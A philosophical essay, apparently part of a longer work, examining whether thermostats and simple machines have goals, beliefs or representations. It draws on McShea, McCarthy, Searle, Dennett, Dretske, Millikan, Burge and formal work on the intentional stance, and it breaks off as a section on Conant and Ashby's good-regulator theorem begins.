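The biologist Daniel McShea looks at a system's physical arrangement to tell whether it has a goal. In his view, a goal-directed system is a small thing that moves within a larger field and takes its direction from that field. For example, a torpedo steers by the sound a ship spreads through the water. According to *Teleology*, this arrangement explains the torpedo's plasticity, because it can start from anywhere within the sound, and its persistence, because the sound is still there if it strays. The sound already around the torpedo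 guides it, although the torpedo can look as if the future is pulling it along.

*Freedom and purpose in biology* (McShea, 2016) argues that goal-directed behaviour needs a balance between direction from above and freedom to wander, so the field must not control the thing it directs completely. If the torpedo had no freedom, it would never make an error to correct.

Unlike Bedau, McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, count a marble in a bowl as goal-directed to a small degree, with gravity as its field. The degree depends on how many levels of fields and contained things there are, and on how many such systems run side by side. On this account, a dung beetle is far more goal-directed than the marble. It uses the Milky Way as a guide to roll its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, and it has further layers of control inside it, along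 with separate systems for avoiding obstacles and regulating its body.

This partly answers Nagel's fear that the concept would become useless, since a property that nearly everything has, such as mass, can still be informative if it comes in degrees. But the torpedo in the empty sea is still a problem, because there is no ship whose sound could guide it. McShea has a better answer for people who search for things that don't exist, because he suggests that human wants are themselves fields inside the brain.

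He developed this suggestion in *Machine wanting* (2013). Wants are physical things or events, he argues, whereas logic deals with relations between propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in a want. A machine that did nothing but logic would therefore never want, prefer or care. Elsewhere McShea describes a purely logical being in the woods that sees a bear charging and works out that the bear will eat it. It does nothing, because it doesn't care. (Chalmers's Vulcan would presumably run if it judged its life worth saving.)

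The argument is weaker than it seems, because the conclusions that follow from a set of propositions don't limit what a machine that handles propositions can do or be. No chain of logic ends in a slice of toast either, but a toaster with a logic chip can make toast, because the chip is a physical thing connected to a heating element. McShea himself allows that machines might want things. He says the field could in principle be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants, though he suspects goal-direction works better with a physical field and may need new hardware.

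In his later work, McShea acknowledges how little supports the idea that wants are fields. In *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action* (2016), he holds that all conscious thought and action is motivated by something like emotion, which is close to Ellis's view. He says his theory suggests a way to study wanting in the brain, but that he has "no idea how to implement it." McShea and Babcock admit that neuroscience doesn't contradict the proposal but gives it no positive support. They also allow that the ball "wants" to reach the bottom of the bowl, using quotation marks to acknowledge how far it is from a person who wants something. Ellis and Newton used quotation marks in the same way for atoms. In both cases, we still need to know what would justify removing them.

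### What kind of goal a thermostat has

The accounts disagree about the marble much more than about the thermostat.

| What a goal requires | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat with its heater | Bacterium near sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own energy and an error signal | No | Yes, if its fuel counts as part of it | Yes |
| A desire and a belief | No | Only if it has them | Only if it has them |
| Plasticity and persistence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
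| Benefit, real or intended | Only if something uses it | Yes, to the people in the house | Yes, to itself |
| Direction by a larger field | Yes, slightly | Yes, but the air is what it directs | Yes, rather more |

On all of these accounts except Taylor's, the thermostat has a fairly good claim to a goal, but only as part of something larger. Rosenblueth and colleagues count a soaring bird as passive because it only controls energy that remains outside it, and a thermostat on a wall does much the same when it switches a heater on. To get active behaviour, we have to include the heater and its fuel. On McShea's account, the air is the small thing that wanders and returns, and the thermostat is part of the larger structure that directs it. On Bedau's, the benefit goes to the people who live in the house. So if anything here has the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C, it is the heating system,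 or the household that uses it, rather than the thermostat alone.

If pursuing something means no more than this, a heating system literally pursues 20 °C. A defender of the argument from directedness to emotion can accept that, but must then explain what else is involved in the pursuits that conscious beings feel. The defender could instead define pursuit as something felt, which would exclude the heating system, but then the argument's second premise would assume its conclusion.

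Having a goal in this sense also doesn't mean that anything in the system is about the goal. The corrections that hold the room near 20 °C also hold the sensor near 20 °C and stop the pipes from freezing. The system is plastic and persistent with respect to all three, but thinking about pipes is different from thinking about air. Some philosophers would say that every goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, which would also explain how a torpedo can seek a ship that isn't there. Tugby finds it hard to see how simple systems could literally have such representations. Even if they do, we would have to find the representation before we could say the system had a goal, so we couldn't use the goal as evidence for the representation.

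A system can also have a goal without producing any feeling, even inside a creature that has feelings. The system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water uses feedback, recovers from disturbances and benefits the animal. A person may feel thirsty when the balance is badly off, but for most of the day the kidneys correct it without the person feeling anything.

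## Can a thermostat be said to have beliefs and desires?

On Taylor's account, a thermostat has a goal only if it desires something and has a belief about how to get it. One could check by opening the case and looking for a part that represents the room's temperature. For John McCarthy and Daniel Dennett, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends instead on how well a description in those terms fits its behavior. Both apply this idea to thermostats, McCarthy more enthusiastically than Dennett.

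### Three beliefs and one goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) ascribes three beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. Each belief corresponds to a state of the device. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK.

He deliberately keeps the list short. The thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", since those words belong to our language and only label one of its states. So objecting that a thermostat has no idea what a room is doesn't yet contradict his view.

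McCarthy calls an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine. He doesn't define a single belief. Instead, he gives criteria for judging a whole list of beliefs that someone proposes for a machine:

- The list should include the obvious consequences of its members.
- It should change sensibly over time, for instance when the machine observes something new.
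- It should be as consistent as possible.
- The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If the machine makes statements, it should believe them, unless we have reason to think it is lying.
- Sometimes the list should include beliefs about the machine's own knowledge.
- It should contain no more beliefs than we need to account for the machine's behaviour.

The last criterion rules out beliefs for stones, because a stone does nothing that a belief would help to explain. McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs by these criteria to solving a coded message. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never fit the same message unless it is very short. A thermostat with three states is like a very short message, so more than one set of beliefs could fit it.

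McCarthy's thermostat meets the criteria that apply to it, because its beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to actions that suit its goal. But he admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose workings we know, though it is most useful when we hardly know how something works. He uses the thermostat because it is simple enough to show what ascribing beliefs involves, and partly, he says, to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy.

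Even so, ascribing beliefs to thermostats can be of some use. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Each hypothesis suggested a different place to look. The actual cause was that a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and failed because a valve was stuck. We can also ascribe the same beliefs to thermostats that measure temperature with different parts.

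McCarthy was mainly interested in larger systems. Even an engineer with a program's complete code may be unable to see what state it is in, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly to help. The engineer might still be able to predict what the program will do by ascribing a few well-chosen beliefs and goals to it. McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time, so a machine can have beliefs without having anything else we associate with a mind. He thinks intelligent behaviour doesn't require love or hate, a view very different from Ellis's.

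### Searle's objection

John Searle thought it was absurd to say that thermostats have beliefs. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of the computer and says he admires McCarthy's courage. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, asks readers to think hard for a minute about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If thermostats have such beliefs, he argues, then minds are everywhere, and the theory can't explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

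According to Searle, we talk as if machines had beliefs because tools extend our own purposes. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but we are speaking metaphorically. He acknowledges that he is asserting, without argument, that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He regards this as a fact that the study of the mind starts from, so he thinks a theory that denies it must be false.

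He does argue more generally that the difference between mental and non-mental things must lie in the things themselves. If it depended on the observer, anyone could decide to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machinery. He excluded telephones and light switches because nobody's knowledge of them is best expressed in terms of beliefs. He had already noted that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, even though they are more complex than thermostats. But we can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child can then predict what will happen without knowing anything about switches. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't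 need a number system if we never counted past one, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

This answers the objection that minds would be everywhere, but it doesn't meet the demand that the difference lie in the things themselves. McCarthy's test depends on how someone can best express what they know. The child may need to talk about beliefs, while the engineer who designed the thermostat doesn't. If that is the whole difference, we learn as much about the child as about the thermostat when the child ascribes beliefs to it.

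### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, tries to avoid this problem while keeping the link between belief and prediction. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does to predict what will happen to a pot left on the heat. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

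From the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want, and what it ought to believe given its situation and what it has been exposed to. Then we predict that it will do whatever it believes will get it what it wants. Dennett claims that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system is a believer in the fullest sense, and there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs.

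The strategy works on people, and to some extent on clams and chess computers. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking another. The worry is that the strategy works on everything. Dennett imagines treating a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He answers that we already knew it would, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so we learned nothing by ascribing them.

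An engineer learns little by ascribing beliefs to a thermostat, and a sufficiently clever observer might learn nothing by ascribing them to us. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Nozick, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. Suppose a Martian and a human are competing at making predictions when they overhear a woman on the phone. She learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision along the way, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

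Dennett concludes that a Martian who never used the intentional stance would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different finger movements and tones of voice, all with roughly the same effect on the market. A description of the particles involved wouldn't show that these are all ways of ordering the shares. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but its success doesn't depend on our choice. Searle's hurricane is therefore a weak objection, because someone who treats a hurricane as a rational agent will predict its path badly.

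The thermostat shows a faint pattern of the same kind, since thermostats with quite different parts respond the same way to a cold room. But we can see that pattern from the design stance. If we know that the device is built to switch off the furnace when its sensor gets warm, we can predict the effect of the candle without mentioning beliefs. Dennett calls the intentional reading of a thermostat a handy "crutch" for people who aren't mechanically minded.

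The intentional stance can also be tempting when it isn't needed to explain behavior. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses an experiment in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed snake-like chains. When a chain picked up a plastic bead as a "head", it swam about collecting loose spheres, growing and speeding up as it did so. One of the physicists joked that it had a bad temper, but known laws of magnetism and fluid flow explain its behavior.

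beim Graben infers that being predictable from the intentional stance is necessary for having beliefs but not sufficient. That is hard to square with Dennett, who writes that predictability is "all there is" to being a believer. Dennett could reply that calling the chain a hungry predator predicts very little. It suggests that the chain will pick up loose spheres, which we have already seen. A hungry animal would also go round a barrier to reach food, and there is no obvious reason to expect that of the chain.

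### Adding to the thermostat

Dennett puts the thermostat at the bottom of the scale of believers. He grants it about half a dozen beliefs, including some about the boiler, and then removes most of their content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most it "believes" that some A is too F, and that doing K will change this. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different parts. A state of the thermostat is about a particular boiler only because someone attached the thermostat to that boiler.

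Next he imagines giving the device an eye that can recognize people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. The improved device also learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it finds out it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses a fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

Each addition makes the device more complicated inside and connects its states to more causes and effects. The state that once only switched on a boiler can now result from a report about Winnipeg or lead to an order for fuel. The device also becomes harder to use for anything else. The old thermostat could control a train's speed without any internal changes, but knowledge of shivering people and fuel prices would be useless for that. Eventually we can't imagine anywhere else the device would work. At that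 point, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

People are at the far end of the same scale. You could change a person's surroundings without their noticing only by moving them to an almost exact copy of the Earth. Dennett finds no magic moment between thermostats and people, but he adds that the difference in degree is so great that understanding a thermostat helps us very little in understanding a person.

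Dennett's story explains well how a state comes to be about one thing and not another, but it is less convincing as proof that beliefs have no definite beginning. Water heated one degree at a time still starts to boil at a particular point. Some philosophers think that a system must contain real representations before it can have beliefs, and a gradual series of improvements doesn't show that they are wrong. None of Dennett's improvements is a feeling, either. The device can recognize that people are shivering and do something about it, but the story doesn't require it to be bothered by their discomfort.

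### Agent or device?

Dennett never says exactly how to measure the advantage of one description over another. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to calculate it. They describe a "device" by a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues. Then they ask how probable the observed behaviour would be under each kind of description. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

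P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent and D is its probability if the system is a device.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacted only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. These inputs have 24 combinations, with four possible moves for each, which allows more than 100 trillion rules. Described as an agent, the triangle had the goal of reaching one of the four balloons, and it usually, but not always, took one of the best steps towards it. Both descriptions were averages over many possibilities, so neither could fit a path perfectly just by picking the possibility that matched it best.

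When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was favored by more than 200 million to one. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was favored by over 900 to one. The agent description was favored by nearly 100,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route was 36 steps. An inefficient pursuit can be better evidence of a goal than an efficient one if it lasts longer and the goal is hard to reach by accident.

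Two other results show the limits of the method. It gave a triangle that moved at random a 92% probability of being a device, although neither description fitted the triangle well, because the calculation only compares the two explanations and doesn't test whether the better one is good. It also classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. One might say that this triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the calculation couldn't consider that explanation because the only goals it included were balloons.

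Orseau and colleagues didn't run the calculation for a thermostat, but they say it is a borderline case between a device and an agent. The device description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting". For a thermostat with a gap around its set point, the device description may have a slight advantage. At 19.7 °C with the heater off, a system that only wanted 20 °C would turn the heater on, while the thermostat waits until 19.5 °C. Adding a second desire, not to wear out the switch, could account for the wait, but it would make the agent description less simple.

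They contrast this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Even the part that picks moves without searching ahead is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its huge list of numerical settings. So the intentional stance can suit a system well even if the system reacts mechanically to each input.

### A goal for every machine

Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals in their experiment. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what happens if we allow any goal and any beliefs. They ignore a system's internal workings and consider only its behaviour, meaning how likely it is to produce each output after any series of inputs.

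They then connect the system to an imaginary world, which they call a teleo-environment. This world receives the system's outputs, sends back inputs, and sometimes registers a "success". The system receives no signal when it succeeds, and its supposed goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible. If no other behaviour would do better in that world, we may describe the system as believing that it lives there and wanting the success. The imaginary world needn't resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

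Take a thermostat with two states. Every minute its sensor reports "cold" or "warm", and it turns the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm". We could try to pair it with an imaginary room that the heater warms, where success means that a visitor finds the room comfortable. But here is a much stranger world that also works:

1. The reports of "cold" and "warm" come at random and have nothing to do with temperature.
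2. Each minute there is a one in ten chance of success, provided the thermostat has never yet broken its rule.
3. Once it breaks the rule, success is impossible for ever.

If the thermostat always follows its rule, it is certain to succeed eventually. If it first breaks the rule in the tenth minute, it has had only ten chances, with about a 65% probability that at least one succeeded. So in this world the thermostat's actual behaviour is better than any alternative, and we can say that it believes it must behave exactly as it does or be doomed.

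The trick doesn't depend on the rule being sensible, and works equally well for the thermostat with crossed wires, which heats warm rooms. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that the same method gives a world of this kind for any system whose outputs are completely determined by what has happened so far.

If a thermostat tosses a coin each minute, some fixed rule always does at least as well, because the thermostat's chance of success is an average of the chances it would have by following various fixed rules. Its behaviour therefore can't be the only best one in any world, though it can tie for best in a world where success is equally likely whatever it does. In general, every system fits some description in terms of goals and beliefs, but only deterministic systems fit one that picks out their behaviour uniquely.

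The result depends on comparing a system with every possible behaviour. Among systems with limited memory, a random strategy can be best. For example, a driver might need the second of two identical exits but be unable to remember whether they have already passed one. They will take the first exit if they always turn off and miss both if they never do, so their best strategy is to toss a coin at each exit.

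Some of McCarthy's criteria are easy to satisfy. He wanted a machine to act rationally given its beliefs, and any system does so in a suitably chosen world. He also wanted beliefs to change sensibly. McGregor and colleagues prove that, if we ignore limits on memory and similar constraints, we can always ascribe beliefs that follow Bayes' rule as new inputs arrive. The system must, however, reason as if it hasn't yet succeeded, because its actions no longer matter once it has. Whether to ascribe beliefs to a system therefore depends mostly on McCarthy's preference for economy.

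### Simplicity and prediction

McGregor and colleagues conclude that if every system fits some goal, we can't identify agents just by checking whether their behaviour is the best way to achieve something. This is a narrower claim than that the intentional stance is empty, which may also seem to follow. They admit that they can't yet use their framework to tell which of the possible descriptions are better than others, and they suspect the answer will involve limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

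The doomed thermostat has a fairly clear flaw. To describe its imaginary world, we have to state the thermostat's rule and then add that breaking it is fatal, which takes longer than stating the rule alone and predicts nothing more. Dennett's lectern has the same flaw. The theorem therefore trivializes a weak version of the stance that accepts any goal that fits, whereas Dennett's version requires the description to be simpler or to predict more.

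The difference appears when the thermostat's surroundings change. Suppose someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner, so that "on" now cools the room. A person who wanted the room at 20 °C would soon notice and reverse how they used the switch, but the thermostat would keep cooling a cold room. The three beliefs and one goal we attributed to it predicted its behaviour well in normal conditions. Here they lead us to expect it to adapt, while the simple rule still predicts what it does. Dennett's improved thermostat might well detect the problem, particularly if it could see people shivering.

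Searle could still object that simplicity depends on who is judging. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probability subjective, because it reflects the observer's assumptions and background knowledge. They also point out that we can rewrite any agent description as a device description by including a program that works out the best action for a given goal. This adds only a fixed length to the description, however long the behaviour goes on. But a device description that contains a goal and a program for pursuing it seems very much like an agent description.

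The observer's assumptions matter most when the two descriptions are about equally useful, as they are for a thermostat. Whether we say it has beliefs is then largely a matter of taste. That isn't so for a person, because nobody has a practical way to predict what people will do over dinner without mentioning what they think and want. So Searle is right that we differ from the thermostat in an important way, but he hasn't ruled out that usefulness explains the difference.

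These views also bear on the second premise of the argument from directedness to emotion. Dennett works out a system's beliefs and desires together, since we can't predict anything from either alone. McGregor and colleagues build both into a single imaginary world. If having beliefs means fitting such a description, only something that also pursues something can have states about the world, which is close to what the premise requires. But this is pursuit only in the sense that helps us predict behaviour. A human scientist and a Vulcan looking for the same cure might be equally predictable from the intentional stance, although only the human would be pleased to find it.

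Strawson's Weather Watchers are harder for these views to accommodate, because they can't act and so have no behaviour to predict. Dennett says in a note that he can't see why we would call beings intelligent if they had no use for communicating, predicting or observing. But the Weather Watchers do observe, and if they really want the sun to come out, then a being can have a desire even when the intentional stance can't be used to predict anything it does.

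## Does a thermostat represent the temperature?

Many older thermostats contain a strip made of brass on one side and iron on the other. WFIU and WTIU (2019), two American public broadcasters, explain how it works. Brass shrinks more than iron as it cools, so in a cold house the strip bends towards the brass side. If it bends far enough, it touches an electrical contact and turns on the heater. As the house warms up, the brass expands and pushes the strip away from the contact.

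On McCarthy's and Dennett's views, a thermostat has beliefs if it is useful enough to describe it that way, so they have little need to look at the strip. Other philosophers think that aboutness is a real feature of a system's states, whether or not describing it is useful. For them, it matters whether the bend in the strip is about the temperature.

### Information with a job to do

The bend carries information about the temperature. Fred Dretske calls this indication. On his account, which Stich (1990) sets out in *Building Belief*, one thing indicates another if the first wouldn't have happened without the second, as smoke indicates fire and tree rings indicate growth.

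Indication is too common to be the same as aboutness. Expanding metal is a natural sign of rising temperature wherever it occurs, as Feser (2010) notes in discussing Dretske. A railway line that lengthens in the sun therefore indicates the temperature, but it isn't about the temperature. Dretske adds that a representation must have the function of indicating something. A thermostat's metal strip represents the temperature because a designer gave it that function by connecting it to a switch, whereas an identical strip in a drawer would bend in the same way without representing anything.

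If the strip gets its function from the designer, it seems to get its aboutness from the designer too. Crane's *Intentionality* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the same situation with books, whose sentences are about things only because writers and readers interpret them. Philosophers call this derived aboutness, as opposed to the original aboutness that the writers' and readers' own thoughts are supposed to have.

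Dretske thinks that learning can produce original aboutness. In Stich's example, a hungry rat can get food by pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. Before training, some state in the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, but it has no effect on bar-pressing. Training connects this state to bar-pressing because of what the state indicates. The state now has the function of indicating that the light is on, though nobody assigned it that function, and Dretske counts it as a belief or something close to one. This account doesn't require the rat to feel anything.

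### A sensor that sticks

Suppose paint makes the thermostat's strip stick in its 21 °C position. The room cools to 12 °C, but the heater stays off. We would naturally say that the thermostat wrongly represents the room as warm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation.

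Indication alone doesn't allow for mistakes. The stuck strip's position no longer depends on the temperature, so it doesn't indicate the temperature, even falsely. But the strip's function is still to indicate the temperature, just as a broken pump's function is still to pump, so on Dretske's account the strip can be wrong. A stuck garden gate isn't wrong about the temperature, because indicating the temperature was never its function.

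McCarthy's trick of holding a candle under the thermostat is a harder case. The strip bends exactly as it should at its own temperature, even though the room is cold. It is wrong if its function is to indicate the temperature of the room, but not if its function is to indicate its own.

Stich's main worry about Dretske's theory is that functions may not be precise enough to settle such questions. The state in the rat's brain indicates that the light is on, but also that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will bring food. In another example, Clyde fumbles with the lock and beats his dog, Fido, when he is drunk, so Fido has learned to hide at the sound of fumbling. Suppose Clyde comes home sober one evening but fumbles because he is carrying shopping. The state that sends Fido to the basement is correct if it represents the sound, but mistaken if it represents that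 Clyde is drunk.

The thermostat's designer, if asked, would probably say that the strip is there to indicate the room's temperature, but we have nobody to ask about Fido. The worry is therefore more serious for original aboutness, which Dretske most wanted to explain. Godfrey-Smith (1992) also argues, in *Indication and adaptation*, that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails, though he thinks the failure points towards a better theory.

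### Functions from history

The philosopher Ruth Millikan does not require a representation to have ever been a reliable sign. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* illustrates her view with an instrument for detecting radiation leaks. If no leak ever occurs, all its alarms are false, but they still represent leaks.

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) defines the "proper function" of a type of thing as, roughly, what earlier examples did that explains why there are more of them. People blink when anything comes too close to their eyes. Most blinks protect them from nothing, but the reflex spread because it occasionally kept something out of an eye, so its function is to keep things out of the eye. New states can have functions too. If a chameleon turns a colour that no chameleon has been before, the colour still has the function of hiding it, because a mechanism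 with that function produced it. Likewise, Millikan can say that even an eccentric belief, such as that persimmons cure mumps, has a function that it fails to perform.

Thermostats have proper functions by this definition, since manufacturers keep copying them because earlier ones kept rooms warm. But the copying depends on people wanting warm rooms, so a defender of the distinction between original and derived aboutness can say that human purposes are part of even this history. Some philosophers think living things differ because they produce their own goals by keeping themselves alive.

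Both theories oddly imply that a working thermostat assembled from scrap by a freak storm would have no function, because it would have no designer and no ancestors. It would keep the room at 20 °C without representing anything, and if it stuck, it wouldn't be misrepresenting the temperature. Dretske similarly accepted that the fuel gauge in an accidental duplicate of his car wouldn't represent the fuel. On these theories, aboutness is real, but we can't always find it by examining how a device works now.

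### Describing and directing

Millikan borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to distinguish two things a representation can do. A list of groceries might be an inventory of what is in a bag or a shopping list. If the list and the bag don't match, the error is in the list when it is an inventory, but in the bag's contents when it is a shopping list. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Millikan calls representations like the inventory "descriptive" and those like the shopping list "directive". Beliefs are descriptive and desires are directive.

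In a digital thermostat, the sensor's reading is supposed to match the room's temperature, as an inventory is supposed to match the contents of a bag. If the reading is 20 °C and the room is at 15 °C, the reading is wrong. The set point has the opposite direction of fit, because the room is supposed to match it. A dial set to 20 °C isn't wrong when the room is at 15 °C, and the heater should warm the room.

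Millikan thinks that some simple representations are both descriptive and directive. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. The call is directive, because its function is to bring the chicks to the food. It is also descriptive, because running to the hen gets them fed only if there is food there. Millikan assumes that the call makes the chicks run directly, without their first forming a belief that there is food, recalling that they want food, and working out what to do. She therefore thinks such representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires, which are useful only to a creature that can combine them by reasoning.

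The closed contact in a metal-strip thermostat fits this description quite well. The contact closes when the room is colder than the setting, which turns on the heater. McCarthy attributed to the thermostat a belief that the room is too cold and a separate goal that the room should be OK. On Millikan's approach, one state could have both contents, with no reasoning needed to connect them.

Her idea also bears on the second premise of the argument from directedness to emotion, that being directed at something involves pursuing it or caring about it. Like Ellis, she uses Gibson's idea that we perceive what we could do. She suggests that when we see a room's layout, we represent where things are, ways to move through the room, and things to grasp, which would make perception partly directive. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations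 both describe and direct, the core claims of function-based theories imply that all representations do. He means this as an objection, but a defender of the second premise might welcome it, because everything that is about something would also have an aim.

But the aim need not involve caring, since a thermostat's closed contact has one too. Millikan herself thinks some representations only describe. For example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard doesn't direct any action until it combines with a desire to stay dry.

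Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, sets a stricter test for directive states. Such a state represents an outcome only if it can bring the outcome about through different behaviours in different circumstances. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Saying that the intention represents getting the ingredient is helpful because it identifies what these behaviours have in common. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract has only one way to do it, so we can describe it simply as a cause.

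The set point of a simple thermostat probably represents nothing by this test, since the device can only switch a heater. The set point of a system that could also close the windows or lower the blinds would more plausibly represent something. But someone could count turning the heater on and turning it off as two behaviours. Ward admits that the test depends on how finely we divide behaviours, and that someone could also count a heart beating 80 times a minute and 90 times a minute as two behaviours.

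### Does the word "representation" explain anything?

Suppose a repairer is trying to find out why a house is cold. She learns that the thermostat's strip is supposed to bend with the temperature and that it has stuck. If someone adds that the strip falsely represents the room as warm, she learns nothing new.

Tyler Burge makes this kind of objection in his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*. According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he holds that representations by their nature can be correct or incorrect, and that psychology can't replace them with reliable signals, even signals that have a function. We can describe a thermostat in terms of such signals without losing anything. De Sá Pereira agrees with Burge that Dretske's theory makes representation trivial by extending it to bacteria and protozoa.

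Burge thinks representation begins with perception, and he closely associates perception with what psychologists call constancies. As you walk towards a door, its image on your retina grows, but the door still looks the same size. To explain this, psychologists need a state that is about the door's size rather than about the image. A thermostat's metal strip has no constancies. It responds to whatever heat reaches it, and nothing in the thermostat distinguishes a warm room from a nearby candle.

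The objection is convincing for the metal strip but less so for devices that are only slightly better. Suppose a thermostat had sensors on three walls and ignored one of them when the sun fell on it. It would keep a steady estimate of the room's temperature as its sensor readings varied, which is at least similar to a constancy. It would also be useful to say that the thermostat had mistaken the room's temperature if, for example, the sun fell on two sensors at once and it ignored the only accurate one. Ward quotes Burge's concession that there are borderline cases between systems that represent and systems that don't.

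Burge also argues that representing accurately isn't a biological function. One reason to agree is that greater accuracy doesn't always help an animal survive, since a rabbit that runs from every rustle may outlive one that is usually right about foxes. But the philosopher Vicente finds three of Burge's arguments for this claim unconvincing. Even if Burge is wrong about biology in general, his objection to counting the strip as a representation could still be right.

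### Watt's governor

The best-known dispute about representation in simple machines concerns James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which Nagel used as an example of a system with a goal. The engine turns a flywheel, which turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle and rise as it spins faster. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. When the engine runs too fast, the rising arms partly close the valve, which slows the engine. When it runs too slowly, the arms fall and open the valve.

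In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed the governor, instead of the computer, as a model for the mind. He thought the governor controls an engine's speed without representing it, and he considered it misleading to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed. In a passage that Ward quotes, he proposes to ask "whether there is any explanatory utility in describing the system in representational terms." He pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations.

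Bechtel replies that an explanation can rely on representations without using the word "representation". He divides the machine into three parts that work on different principles. Steam pressure drives the flywheel, the spinning lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The valve has no direct connection to the flywheel's speed and can respond to that speed only because the angle of the arms stands in for it. Bechtel thinks we can't understand why the governor works without seeing this.

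If we replaced the arms with an electrical speedometer and a small motor that turns the valve, almost every physical detail would change, but the engine would still run at a steady speed because something would still carry information about the speed to the valve. Bechtel's description covers both machines, so it does explain something. Van Gelder could accept this and say that "carries information about the speed to the valve" is enough, without "represents". If the spindle came loose, the arms would drop and the valve would open while the engine was already racing. Bechtel could call this misrepresentation, but an engineer could explain the accident without the word.

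Ward sides with van Gelder, though she asks whether the arms represent how far the valve should open, not whether they represent the engine's speed. The arms can move the valve in only one way, so they fail her test for directive representations. The two sides agree on how the governor works, and their disagreement is largely about how much to require of a representation. If information with a function is enough, the governor and the thermostat both have representations. Burge requires more, so on his view neither has them.

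### Must a good regulator contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a mathematical paper whose title claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If they had proved this, any thermostat that worked well would have to be a model of its room, which would seem to settle the dispute.

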